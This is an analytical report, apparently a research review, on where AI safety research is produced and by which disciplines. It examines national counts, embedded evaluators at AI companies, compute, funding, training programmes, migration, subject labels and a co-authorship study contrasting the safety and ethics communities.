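Apart from Japan, these countries differ by less than a factor of two in safety articles per researcher, even though the United States has almost 17 times as many researchers as Italy. The American rate is in the middle of the range, and would still be there, at about 66, if ETO's records still included the articles that seem to have lost their American affiliation.

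This seems inconsistent with the American relative share of 2.2 for 2017 to 2022, which compared safety articles with AI articles. One possible reason is that many Americans who work on AI are in companies and publish few papers of any kind, so they would raise the number of researchers but add few AI articles.

The regions with few safety papers also have few AI papers. According to Stanford HAI, sub-Saharan Africa had 0.8% of AI publications in 2024, and Latin America and the Caribbean had 1.2%. Those shares rise to 1.3% and 1.9% excluding publications with no known region. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 15% of the world's people, so most of its shortfall in safety research reflects a shortfall in AI research as a whole. Latin America may have a further shortfall in safety, since it has only about 1% of the Azmi corpus, but that figure rests on about six papers.

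### AI companies and their unreleased models

Researchers who want to study a model before its release need the developer's permission and, increasingly, need to work from its office. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Anthropic provided equipment and workspace on its premises to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors.

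OpenAI followed in November with agreements for embedded assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a secure on-site environment among the conditions. Six people from Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are narrower. Transluce's staff get six weeks on site and can use at least one internal-only model and read models' raw reasoning. OpenAI must approve each staff member, and they can't publish results about internal-only models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

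Evaluators have good reasons to want to work inside AI companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a dangerous model could do harm inside the company developing it long before its release. It also points out that the risk depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures, which outside evaluators can't see if they are given only the finished model.

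Researchers elsewhere may be unable to check the evaluators' findings. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Living nearby probably also helps informally. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges treats this as a reason to doubt METR's independence. The social ties and shared workspace also give researchers who need contacts at these companies a reason to move to Berkeley.

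All this helps to explain the cluster of safety organisations in the Bay Area, but not the national totals. ETO's data stop in 2024, before the embedded evaluators arrived in late 2026. Germany ranks third in ETO's table but has none of the 95 notable AI models from 2025 on Stanford HAI's list. Much safety research doesn't need unreleased models. Interpretability, the largest subject among the tracker's safety papers, requires access to a model's internal workings, but anyone with enough computing power can get that by downloading an open-weight model. Location isn't always decisive, since a London organisation like Apollo can send people to San Francisco for a few months, though a small group in Accra would find that much harder to afford.

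### Computing power

Researchers in poorer countries often cite a lack of computing power. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) describes researchers in the Global South who have little computing power and few labelled examples to train or test with. *Beyond Automation* (2025) says that poorly funded universities, including some in rich countries, rely on services such as Google Colab, which limits how long an experiment can run and may not have a suitable processor available. Neither paper measures how much research these shortages prevent.

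The MATS programme offered each fellow $12,000 for computing in summer 2026, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. It now advertises $24,000, which is more than the fellow's stipend of $19,200. Even a capable doctoral student can't run the same experiments on free services.

However, computing power is a poor predictor of where safety research happens. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but American researchers have far fewer than ten times as many safety articles as Chinese researchers. The number of data centres is a crude measure, because they vary enormously in size and most don't serve researchers. Scientists can also rent processors in another country over the internet, so most of them probably lack the money to rent computing power rather than a data centre nearby.

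### Philanthropic and state money

Open Philanthropy's importance is consistent with the Bay Area cluster, since its main office is in San Francisco and it has supported many of the area's organisations. The 120 papers probably understate its role, because an organisation may not acknowledge a grant that pays for staff and rent in every paper it produces, and the tracker looked only at the start of the acknowledgements. Even so, 84% of the 2026 papers showed no link to any listed funder or organisation, so philanthropy can't be the main reason the wider field is located where it is.

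The British government's AI Security Institute has 50 of London's 119 technical FTEs, more than any other organisation on McAleese's technical list. Without it, London's share would fall from 20% to about 12%.

Private investment is a poor measure of AI spending in China. Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, reports $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2025, 23 times the $12.4 billion in China. She cautions that this comparison understates Chinese spending, because state-backed guidance funds put an estimated $912 billion into various industries, including AI, between 2000 and 2023. That averages $38 billion a year, but nobody has separated out the share for AI, let alone for safety. Guidance funds also seek financial returns, so they are more likely to invest in companies than to fund university research.

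Publications are better evidence that the Chinese state supports research directly. According to Stanford HAI, government institutions produced 25% of Chinese AI publications in 2024 and no more than 13% of American ones. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body, ranks third in ETO's table for AI safety research.

Companies may soon become a large source of funding for outside evaluation. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The evaluators they fund will work inside AI companies, so the money could strengthen the existing clusters.

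### Training programmes and where fellows live

Each MATS cohort has about 120 fellows and about 100 mentors, according to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, and most of them work in Berkeley or London. MATS strongly encourages fellows to attend in person and decides on remote participation case by case, based mainly on the mentor's preference, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. More than 80% of fellows then receive a funded extension of six to twelve months, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*. Fellows can spend the extension elsewhere, but MATS's *Summer 2022* page describes them as working mainly from the Berkeley and London offices.

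A new researcher may therefore spend a year in Berkeley or London at the stage when most people find their collaborators and first jobs. That probably affects where they settle, though MATS's published results cover what alumni do, not where they live.

MATS probably resulted from the clusters more than it caused them. It recruits mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other organisations in the two cities, so it had good reason to open offices there. By McAleese's dates, OpenAI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI were working on safety in the Bay Area by 2016, before MATS began in 2021. MATS also led only about 2% of the tracker's safety papers, too few to have much effect on national totals.

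### Visas and conference travel

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, which often expect an author to attend. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025) calls this a barrier for researchers from the Global South, who face expensive and complicated visa applications for events usually held in the Global North. *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025) suggests that travel costs and language may keep such researchers out of the leading conferences, but most of its interviewees were from the Global North, so it couldn't test this.

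MATS's arrangements suggest that visa problems keep some fellows out of the United States. The programme helps fellows get J-1 visas, which the United States issues for exchange visits, and *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow* offers London as an alternative for anyone who can't get one. The number of papers lost this way is unknown.

Travel does not appear to be the main obstacle to publishing for under-represented regions. Journals don't require travel, and they published 63% of AI papers in 2024, compared with 24% for conferences, according to Stanford HAI. Yet Africa and Latin America are scarce in the Azmi corpus and in AI publications generally, both of which include journals. Visas more plausibly affect who meets future collaborators and employers than whether a country publishes at all.

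### Migration

Researchers who move to the United States publish their later papers from there, but according to Lynch, the number of AI scholars moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017. Stanford HAI's chapter measures mobility as net flow (arrivals minus departures), so the 89% drop may partly reflect more people leaving.

The United States still gains more people than it loses, but its net gain fell from an average of 325 a month at the peak in 2022 to 26 a month in 2025. India had the largest net loss in 2025, at about 17 a month.

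These flows are small compared with the number of researchers already in place. A gain of 325 a month is about 3,900 a year, less than 2% of the 220,520 people whom Zeki counts in the United States, and the 2025 rate is about 0.1%. Even if the decline continues, it will take years to change national rankings substantially. Past migration may have contributed far more to the American lead, because gains accumulate over many years. The data also miss some migration because Zeki identifies people by their work in AI, so a student who leaves Lagos for a doctorate in Boston and only then starts to publish may never appear as a Nigerian loss.

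### English as the language of publication

English affects which papers a database includes, but it could also reduce how much research people do, because writing in a second language takes time and reviewers may be harsher on imperfect prose. This may still hinder individual researchers a good deal, but it explains little about the ranking of countries. Germany has more safety articles than the United Kingdom in ETO's English-only corpus, and France and Italy have more per AI researcher than Canada or the United States. Universities in Nigeria, Kenya and Ghana teach in English, yet none of those countries is among the leaders.

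### Which explanations fit China

China has a little over half as many safety articles as the United States, but it lacks most of the Bay Area's advantages. This makes it a useful test of any explanation for why some countries produce more safety research than others.

| Measure | China's figure as a share of the American one |
|---|---|
| AI publications, 2024 | 244% |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 60% |
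| Data centres | Under 10% |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | 4% |
| Safety articles, 2019 to 2024 | 57% |
| Highly cited safety articles, 2019 to 2024 | 56% |

China produces far more research than data centres and private investment would predict. American philanthropy, fellowships in Berkeley and London, migration to the United States and the use of English don't explain this output either, because none of them favours China. Nor does access to unreleased American models, although Chinese companies have their own models.

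The number of notable models predicts China's level in safety research almost exactly, but this may be luck, because its prediction for Germany is far off. The number of AI publications correctly predicts that China's output is large, but overestimates it. The 244% figure is too high, because Stanford HAI had no country for 39% of the publications in 2024, and the American share fell as the share without a country rose. ETO's data for 2017 to 2022 give 139%, still more than twice China's actual level in safety.

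The best explanation seems to be that China has a large domestic research base with substantial state support, and that many of its researchers work on subjects other than safety, such as computer vision. This would also explain why China ranks second in ETO's broad count although most of the dedicated organisations are elsewhere. The companies, philanthropists and training programmes of the Bay Area and London matter much more to those organisations than to the thousands of university researchers who make up the rest of the field.

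### Programmes to widen entry

MATS removes several of the practical barriers. It pays fellows a stipend and covers their housing, food, travel and computing, as well as the cost of a J-1 visa if they need one. People without savings or a well-funded laboratory can therefore take part if they are selected, though they usually have to move for a few months.

MATS had supported 446 fellows over four years when it invited applications for summer 2026. It reported that they had co-authored more than 150 papers and that about 80% of alumni worked in AI safety or security. Its newer figures show more than 215 publications and put the share of alumni working in these areas at 75%, counting only those from before 2026. If 80% of the 446 fellows stayed in the field, they would number about 360, a third of McAleese's total headcount. This suggests that MATS has trained a remarkable share of the field,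 that the headcount is much too low, or quite possibly both.

The employment rate doesn't show how many people MATS brought into AI safety, because there is no comparison with similar applicants it rejected. Many of its fellows were presumably heading for the field already. A 2025 alumni survey asked what difference the programme had made, but *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns that the 123 people who chose to respond were disproportionately engaged and successful. None of these results includes fellows' countries of origin, so they can't show whether the programme has widened participation geographically.

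Other proposals would let researchers stay where they are. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism* asks AIES and FAccT to create special tracks for work on the Global South and to publish papers without requiring their authors to attend. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* sets out a research plan for students with little computing power, based on methods that adjust only a small part of an existing model. Students could use them to study failures that English-language safety tests miss, such as those in conversations that mix Hindi and English.

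## The disciplines represented and missing

Computer scientists write most of the AI safety research that anyone has counted. The amount that comes from philosophers, lawyers, economists and others is much less clear, and estimates of the non-technical share range from 1.3% to 45%. They vary so widely because some are based on the journal or conference where a paper appeared, some on its subject, and others on the jobs of people in the field.

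### How a paper gets its discipline

Papers in Scopus get their subject labels from the journal or proceedings that published them. Scopus staff assign these labels when they add a journal or book series to the database, based on its aims and contents, according to Elsevier's *What are Scopus subject area categories and ASJC codes?*.

*Lecture Notes in Computer Science*, a series of conference proceedings, supplies 50 of the 608 documents in Azmi and colleagues' corpus, more than any other source. In 2017, Scimago, which uses Scopus data, listed the series under both computer science and mathematics. If Scopus has kept those labels, the series accounts for 35% of the 141 papers in the corpus that count as mathematics, whatever the papers are about.

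Authors often disagree with the subject categories of the journals they publish in. Álvarez-Llorente, Guerrero-Bote and De-Moya-Anegón (2023), in *Creating a collection of publications categorized by their research guarantors*, asked corresponding authors to classify their own papers from 2020, and 13,449 replied. Only 65% of the categories they chose were among the journal's, even though the survey had asked them to use those where possible. Disagreement is probably less common for broad subjects, because the survey used 285 narrow categories, and two branches of computer science would count as different categories. Authors also make mistakes, and some filed papers under library science that cited nothing from that field.

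Labelling each paper separately would be better, but Rew (2025), in *Modernising the ASJC*, found it difficult to do with machine learning.

A paper's venue does not always reflect its discipline. Among the most cited documents in the Azmi corpus, a survey of machine-learning researchers' views on ethics and governance appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, and a psychological experiment on how people judge robots' moral decisions appeared in a robotics journal. Conversely, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy published a paper on safety engineering with Joshua Fox in *Topoi*, a philosophy journal. According to its call for papers, *The Perils of Artificial Intelligence*, a special issue of another philosophy journal, would include work by "leading AI Safety researchers" on how to control AI. Papers like these count towards the humanities regardless of who wrote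 them.

### Correcting the Azmi table

Azmi and colleagues give each subject's share of all the labels in their corpus. Dividing the number of papers with a label by 608 gives a more useful figure.

| Subject | Papers with the label | Share of labels | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 455 | 40.3% | 74.8% |
| Engineering | 163 | 14.4% | 26.8% |
| Mathematics | 141 | 12.5% | 23.2% |
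| Arts and humanities | 77 | 6.8% | 12.7% |
| Social sciences | 77 | 6.8% | 12.7% |
| Medicine | 40 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Decision sciences | 33 | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Business, management and accounting | 24 | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Economics, econometrics and finance | 10 | 0.9% | 1.6% |

At least 75% of the papers studied by Azmi and colleagues are in technical fields, since 455 are labelled as computer science. The share is higher if some engineering or mathematics papers don't also have that label. Azmi and colleagues put the share at about 67%, but that is the percentage of labels, not papers, that are for computer science, engineering or mathematics. Those three subjects have 759 labels out of a total of about 1,129, or nearly two per paper. The total is inferred from the 455 computer science labels, which are 40.3% of all labels (455 ÷ 0.403).

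The figure for non-technical fields has the same problem. Azmi and colleagues say that about 13.6% of the publications are in the social sciences or the humanities, but this is the share of labels (154 of 1,129), not publications. The table doesn't show how many papers have both labels, so the true share could be anywhere from 12.7% of the corpus (77 papers, if they all have both) to 25.3% (154 papers, if none has both).

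The range is even wider if "social sciences" is defined most broadly. Scopus groups decision sciences, business, economics and psychology with the social sciences and humanities. Psychology isn't in the table, which omits subjects with fewer than ten papers, so it has at most nine. Adding all of these raises the upper limit to 230 papers, or 37.8%. This limit is generous because decision sciences includes a lot of mathematical work on optimisation.

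Law, philosophy and political science have no broad subject area of their own in Scopus, so the table can't show how many papers they contributed. Azmi and colleagues call law and ethics "a marginal component" of the social sciences and humanities but give no number for either.

### What conference papers study

Classifying papers by subject avoids labels that describe the venue rather than the paper. The conference tracker classified its 2,328 safety papers this way. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) similarly classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences, three of them on ethics, between 2020 and 2025 and found 2,182 safety papers.

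| Subject | Conference tracker | Silva |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28.2%) | 761 (34.9%) |
| Alignment training (teaching a model to behave as intended) | 457 (19.6%) | 398 (18.2%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (12.8%) | 127 (5.8%) |
| Red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) | 286 (12.3%) | 422 (19.3%) |
| Policy and governance | 26 (1.1%) | 21 (1.0%) |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 (0.3%) | 6 (0.3%) |
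| AI welfare (whether AI systems can be harmed) | 2 (0.1%) | 1 (under 0.1%) |

The last three subjects, which are the least technical, together make up 1.5% of the tracker's papers and 1.3% of Silva's. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the counts were independent, because both include the same three large machine-learning conferences and both used DeepSeek models to classify papers.

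These percentages are low partly because Silva put each paper in a single class, and most non-technical work went into ethics. The ethics class includes 183 papers on governance and law and 313 on normative and philosophical foundations. If all of these counted as safety, 524 of 2,678 safety papers would be non-technical, or 19.6%. Some surely don't belong there, such as papers on anti-discrimination law, but moving the boundary between ethics and safety could multiply the non-technical share by up to fifteen.

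In Silva's data, safety papers are about as common at ethics conferences as at machine-learning and language-processing conferences. They made up 3.7% of papers at the three ethics conferences (63 of 1,708) and 3.1% at the other seven. Silva concluded that safety research barely enters the ethics conferences because 97.1% of the safety papers appeared at the other seven, but the ethics conferences published far fewer papers overall.

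Counting papers at machine-learning conferences understates non-technical work, mainly because much of it is published elsewhere. Reviewers at these conferences usually expect a new method or an experiment, which a legal argument doesn't have. The Azmi corpus includes 231 documents from journals, 40 book chapters and six books, all of which such a count would miss.

### A systematic review of journals and conferences

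For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched Scopus and Web of Science for AI papers that used words such as "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed citations from 11 influential papers, and selected 383 papers after reading them.

The most common concern in the papers in this review was noise and outliers in data, followed by a lack of monitoring. The largest group of papers developed and tested algorithms. Others simulated agents, proposed ways to evaluate systems or set out ethical design processes. About 10% presented algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without testing them. The review had no separate category for law and classed papers on whether AI systems could be legal persons as purely philosophical work.

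The review shows that AI safety research covers many subjects, but it isn't a good measure of how much of that research is non-technical. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded papers whose stated motivation did not include a need for safe AI algorithms, which must have removed a lot of research on law and policy. They also ended their search on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit on AI safety opened, so they missed the governance research that followed.

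### The authors' own disciplines

For *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025) collected 101,919 papers posted to four computer science categories on arXiv between 2014 and 2024. They inferred each author's discipline from the author's earlier publications. If at least 90% of those publications were in one broad area, they assigned the author to that area; otherwise, they assigned the author to two. They then used a classifier to find sentences in the papers about ethical or social concerns, including safety.

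Teams with a social scientist or humanist wrote 25.7% of those sentences in 2014 but only 3.8% in 2024. The share written by teams of computer scientists alone rose from 49.0% to 71.2%. The 3.8% slightly understates the first group's share, because the study counts teams that also included a natural scientist or medical researcher separately. The study also covers much more than safety, since a sentence on medical imaging or hate speech could count.

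The study's main limit, though, is the choice of arXiv. Markus and colleagues chose it to study the technical community, and they left out journals in other fields. Their results show that social scientists have lost ground in the technical literature on these concerns, but not whether they are writing less about AI in their own journals.

Future counts that rely on arXiv may miss even more non-technical work. Since 31 October 2025, its computer science section has accepted review articles and position papers only after they have passed peer review at a journal or conference, according to *Attention Authors* (2025). Work in philosophy, law and policy is often an argument for a position, so the rule will probably affect it more than it affects experimental work. A fall in such papers after that date could result from the rule.

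### Philosophy

Philosophy can look scarce in AI safety research if a dataset leaves out journals. *Philosophical Studies* is the fourth most frequent source in the Azmi corpus, five papers behind NeurIPS, but it is absent from the tracker, which doesn't include journals.

*Philosophical Studies* may rank high largely because of one special issue. In June 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit that ran a fellowship for philosophers that year, advertised an issue of the journal on AI safety. That issue alone could account for most of the journal's dozen papers. They would still be philosophy papers, but they wouldn't show that philosophy journals publish this much on AI safety every year.

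Philosophers also work on subjects that look technical. D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, survey the areas where philosophers have contributed most or could do so. These include interpretability, scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than their designers) and corrigibility (roughly, whether a system lets people correct it or switch it off). A philosopher's paper on interpretability would probably count as technical in any classification by subject.

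Some philosophy is too new or too informal for Scopus. PhilArchive, an online archive for philosophers, lists unpublished manuscripts alongside other work on its *artificial intelligence safety* page. Löhr writes in *Editorial of the Inaugural Volume of "Philosophy of AI"* that the first volume of this new journal opens with a paper on the ways humanity might survive advanced AI. It is hard for a new journal to get into Scopus quickly, because few articles indexed there cite it yet.

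The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Their definition would change all these counts. Many of the 4,226 papers in Silva's ethics class would become safety papers, which would raise the non-technical share.

Philosophy seems to be a small but well-established part of AI safety research. It looks almost absent in conference counts because those counts cover few of the venues where philosophers publish.

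### Law and political science

Legal scholars study who is liable when an AI system causes harm, what regulators can require of developers, and how certification might work. They publish mostly in law reviews and books. No law review appears among the 17 sources with more than three papers in the Azmi corpus, but this could be because legal scholars write about "liability" or "regulation" without using the phrase "AI safety".

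Law is the clearest case of a discipline that nobody has counted properly. Conferences publish more on law than their counts of safety papers show. Silva found 140 papers on regulation and standards, compared with 21 on policy and governance that counted as safety. English-language databases also miss more legal research than technical research.

Political scientists study topics such as competition between states, international agreements and public opinion. Their work is also scattered across journals and conference proceedings. The survey of machine-learning researchers appeared in a computer science journal, and an essay on the rhetoric of an AI race in the proceedings of AIES, a conference on AI and ethics.

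Much policy research is never submitted to a journal, because think tanks and government bodies publish their own reports. The 2025 headcount suggests that the tracker misses a lot of this work. It included about 500 non-technical staff, 45% of the total. Some of them are advocates, so 45% is too high as a share of research. But if even a fifth do research, that is about 100 people, and the tracker found only 26 papers on policy and governance in eight years.

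### Economics

Ten papers in the Azmi corpus are labelled economics, and 24 are labelled business. Economists can study why a company might neglect safety when its rivals don't, or how insurance and liability would change its behaviour. ETO's rules would exclude much of this work because they leave out most research on changing other people's incentives.

Economists often circulate working papers for years before a journal accepts them, so some of their work is probably not counted. But there is no sign in the other sources of a large uncounted literature like the one in law. Neither the tracker nor Silva has a category for economics. The closest category, strategy and forecasting, has eight papers in one and six in the other.

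Ideas from economics are easier to find in AI safety research than economists are. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh describe theoretical work that treats advanced AI as a rational agent trying to maximise its utility. Economists have long used similar models of people and companies, though computer scientists and philosophers use them too. Economics seems less well represented than philosophy in this evidence, but ten papers are too few to estimate the difference.

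### Psychology

Fewer than ten papers in the Azmi corpus are labelled psychology, yet two of the twenty most cited documents are about moral judgement. Neither appeared in a psychology journal. One is the experiment on judging robots. The other, from NeurIPS, is a test of how well language models account for people's judgements about when breaking a rule is acceptable.

Silva's data suggest that psychological research is scarce at conferences, not just hidden by labels. About 24 of the safety papers (1.1%) included a study of people, compared with 10.5% of the ethics papers. This gap is surprising because developers train many models using answers that people have judged, and people decide whether to trust the result.

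Silva's classification used only titles and abstracts, so it would miss a small user study mentioned only in the body of a paper. It also omits psychology journals and conferences on human-computer interaction. But the same limits apply to the ethics papers, and nearly ten times as many ethics papers as safety papers included studies of people. The evidence of scarcity is therefore stronger for psychology than for law or philosophy, at least within the technical literature.

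### Safety engineering

Safety engineers design aircraft, power stations and other systems so that failures are rare and don't lead to disaster. Their work is technical, so a simple comparison between technical and non-technical research doesn't show them separately. "Safety engineering" is a keyword on 52 documents in the Azmi corpus, or 8.6%. Azmi and colleagues call these author keywords, but 26 documents have the keyword "Article", which hardly any author would choose. Scopus probably supplied some of the keywords, so the 52 documents may include papers whose authors would not have described them as safety engineering.

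Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that AI safety research is a natural extension of safety engineering. They point out that work on keeping an AI agent within limits resembles control theory, which engineers use to keep machines stable, and that formal verification of AI systems grew out of methods for checking software and hardware.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, is less convinced that AI researchers have adopted the engineers' standards. Commercial aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, and its regulators want evidence about specific ways an aircraft could fail. Navaie checked ten AI alignment papers for similar practices. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break the system.

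Ten papers are a very small sample, and Navaie classified them alone. The true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%, according to the study's confidence interval. Still, researchers may often write about safety engineering but seldom use its methods to check their results. A count of labels or keywords would show only how often they write about it.

### How large the non-technical minority is

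| Source | What counts as non-technical | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Silva | Safety papers on policy, strategy or AI welfare | 1.3% |
| Conference tracker | Safety papers on policy, strategy or AI welfare | 1.5% |
| Silva, with a wider definition of safety | The same subjects, plus governance, law and philosophy from the ethics class | 19.6% |
| Azmi and colleagues | Documents labelled as social sciences or humanities | 12.7% to 25.3% |
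| Azmi and colleagues, with related labels | The same, plus decision sciences, business, economics and psychology | 12.7% to 37.8% |
| 2025 headcount | Staff in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work | 45% |

Most AI safety work is technical, and the evidence for this is strong. The Azmi search is unusually good at finding philosophy and policy, because authors in those fields like to use the phrase "AI safety", yet 75% of the documents it found are labelled computer science. Some of those labels are wrong, but about a third of the documents with that label would have to be non-technical to bring the computer science share down to half. The headcount also favours non-technical work, since it misses many academics who study robustness or interpretability without calling it AI safety.

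The size of the minority is much less certain. The lowest figures come from conferences that publish little non-technical research of any kind, and the highest includes people who may not do research. The Azmi range avoids both problems but depends on labels that don't record an author's training. A better estimate would need a sample that included law reviews, philosophy journals and policy reports as well as conferences, and a check of each author's discipline.

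## How far researchers work across disciplines

A field can include many disciplines whose members never work together, so a table of disciplines doesn't measure collaboration. If computer scientists wrote 50 papers on AI safety and philosophers wrote another 50, with no joint papers, the table would show an even split. It would show the same split if each of the 100 papers had one author from each discipline. Distinguishing the two cases requires data on co-authorship or citations.

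Azmi and colleagues give the most direct figures, reporting that computer scientists worked with ethicists or legal scholars on less than 7% of the co-authored papers in their corpus. Since 474 of the 608 documents have at least two authors, that means 33 papers at most. They also put cross-referencing between technical and governance research at less than 10%.

The paper doesn't explain how either number was obtained. Scopus subject labels describe journals, not people, and the methods section mentions no step for assigning authors to disciplines. The cross-referencing figure appears in a passage about keywords that occur together, but data on shared keywords can't show who cites whom.

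Even if the 7% figure is correct, it means little without knowing what share of authors belongs to each group. If 4% of authors were ethicists or legal scholars and the rest were computer scientists, about 8% of randomly matched pairs would include one author from each group, so 7% would suggest almost no separation. If 10% were ethicists or legal scholars, the random rate would be 18%, and 7% would suggest strong separation.

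### AI safety and AI ethics

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, document their methods much better, but they compare two research communities rather than disciplines. They trace AI safety to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that machines far more capable than people could cause a catastrophe. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned these worries into a technical agenda, with problems such as reward hacking and scalable oversight.

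AI ethics researchers usually start from the harm existing systems do, particularly to people who are already disadvantaged. They ask who is responsible for that harm and whose values a system serves, and they draw on applied ethics and social studies of technology as well as computer science. ETO's definition of AI safety includes unwanted bias, so its corpus includes work from both the AI safety and AI ethics communities.

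Some ethics researchers argue that speculation about future catastrophes diverts money and attention from people whom AI harms now. Some engineers object that calls for justice are hard to translate into changes to a model. But the safety and ethics communities also share problems, such as opaque models, which safety researchers tend to study as interpretability and ethics researchers as transparency. *Views on AI Aren't Binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes the communities as overlapping and the opposition between them as a false binary.

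### Building a network of authors

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences were on machine learning or language processing, two were on AI ethics (AIES and FAccT) and one was on secure and trustworthy machine learning. They searched the papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model remove those whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

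Each paper's score is the number of its safety keywords divided by the total number of its safety and ethics keywords. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. Papers that score 1 are classed as purely safety, those that score 0 as purely ethics, and the rest as mixed. Only 9.5% of papers were mixed. Each author's score is calculated the same way, using all their papers. The co-authorship network covers the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and links any two who have written a paper together.

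Here is an invented network of six authors. Ann, Ben and Cal work on safety, and Dee, Eve and Fay work on ethics.

```
Ann ----- Ben            Eve ----- Fay
   \     /                  \     /
    \   /                    \   /
     Cal -------------------- Dee
```

Homophily is the share of links that join people from the same group. Six of the seven links do, so overall homophily is 86%. Four links involve a safety author, and three of those join two safety authors, so the safety group's figure is 75%. The ethics group's figure is the same. The overall figure is higher because the link between Cal and Dee, the only one between the groups, is one of seven links overall but one of four for each group.

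Cal and Dee are bridging authors. In six of the nine possible pairings of a safety author with an ethics author, the shortest path between the two runs through Cal as an intermediary. If Cal left, no path would connect the two groups.

A null model estimates how much of this homophily would occur by chance. One type keeps the links and shuffles the labels. Six of the 15 possible pairs of authors share a label, so shuffling would give an average homophily of 40%, far below the observed 86%. Another keeps each author's number of links but randomly changes which authors are linked.

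### What the 83.1% counts

Homophily in the real network was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. Roytburg and Miller interpret the overall figure to mean that more than four in five collaborations are between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics".

The homophily calculation can't have included only purely safety and purely ethics authors. Under the study's scoring rule, an author belongs to one of these groups only if all of their papers are purely in that field, so a purely safety author and a purely ethics author can never share a paper. Homophily between them would have been 100% by definition. The links that cross between the groups must involve authors with mixed records, who make up 51% of the network.

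Roytburg and Miller probably sorted mixed authors into safety or ethics, presumably by which vocabulary predominated. Their group figures imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between the two groups, so 491 of every 591 links, or 83.1%, are within a group. The same arithmetic reproduces, to within rounding, all ten overall figures they give for their networks of authors and papers, which leaves no links for a third group. The 83.1% would then be the share of links between people who lean the same way.

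In the invented network, Cal and Dee are both mixed authors if their joint paper uses both vocabularies. Only two of the seven links (29%) then join people who work exclusively on one subject, while six (86%) join people who lean the same way.

The number of mixed authors also suggests a milder divide. If every author in the network had two papers, drawn at random from the corpus, about 59% of authors would be mixed. The actual share is 51%, even though many authors have more than two papers, which should raise it. So researchers specialise, but about half of those who publish repeatedly have used the vocabulary of both communities.

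A homophily of 83.1% is still well above the 51% or so that random labels would produce, given how the links divide between the groups. But this comparison exaggerates the separation, because the papers that create the links also determine the authors' labels. For example, two people who wrote their only two papers together will always have the same label.

Suppose instead that two authors have two papers each, one of them joint, and that a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics. An author with one paper on each subject is labelled by another toss. The two authors will get the same label 62.5% of the time, even though neither prefers a subject or a kind of colleague. Shuffling the authors' labels doesn't correct for this. A better test would be to shuffle the papers' labels and then recompute each author's label.

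The keywords may also reflect differences in vocabulary more than a division between groups of researchers. "Explainability" and "AI transparency" are on the safety list, while "transparency" is on the ethics list. A researcher who studies why an algorithm rejected a job applicant could be placed in either group depending on which term they use. The language model that filtered the papers also classified each one as safety or ethics, but Roytburg and Miller don't report how often its labels matched the keyword labels.

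The two groups also don't correspond to disciplines. AIES and FAccT supplied 1,349 of the papers, and 2,959 papers were purely ethics, so at least 54% of the purely ethics papers came from technical conferences. Many people in the ethics group are therefore probably computer scientists, and a link between the groups may join two people with the same training. The study covers only the twelve conferences, so it leaves out philosophy journals and law reviews. It is evidence of a divide between research topics, but much weaker evidence about whether computer scientists write with philosophers or lawyers.

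### How much depends on a few authors

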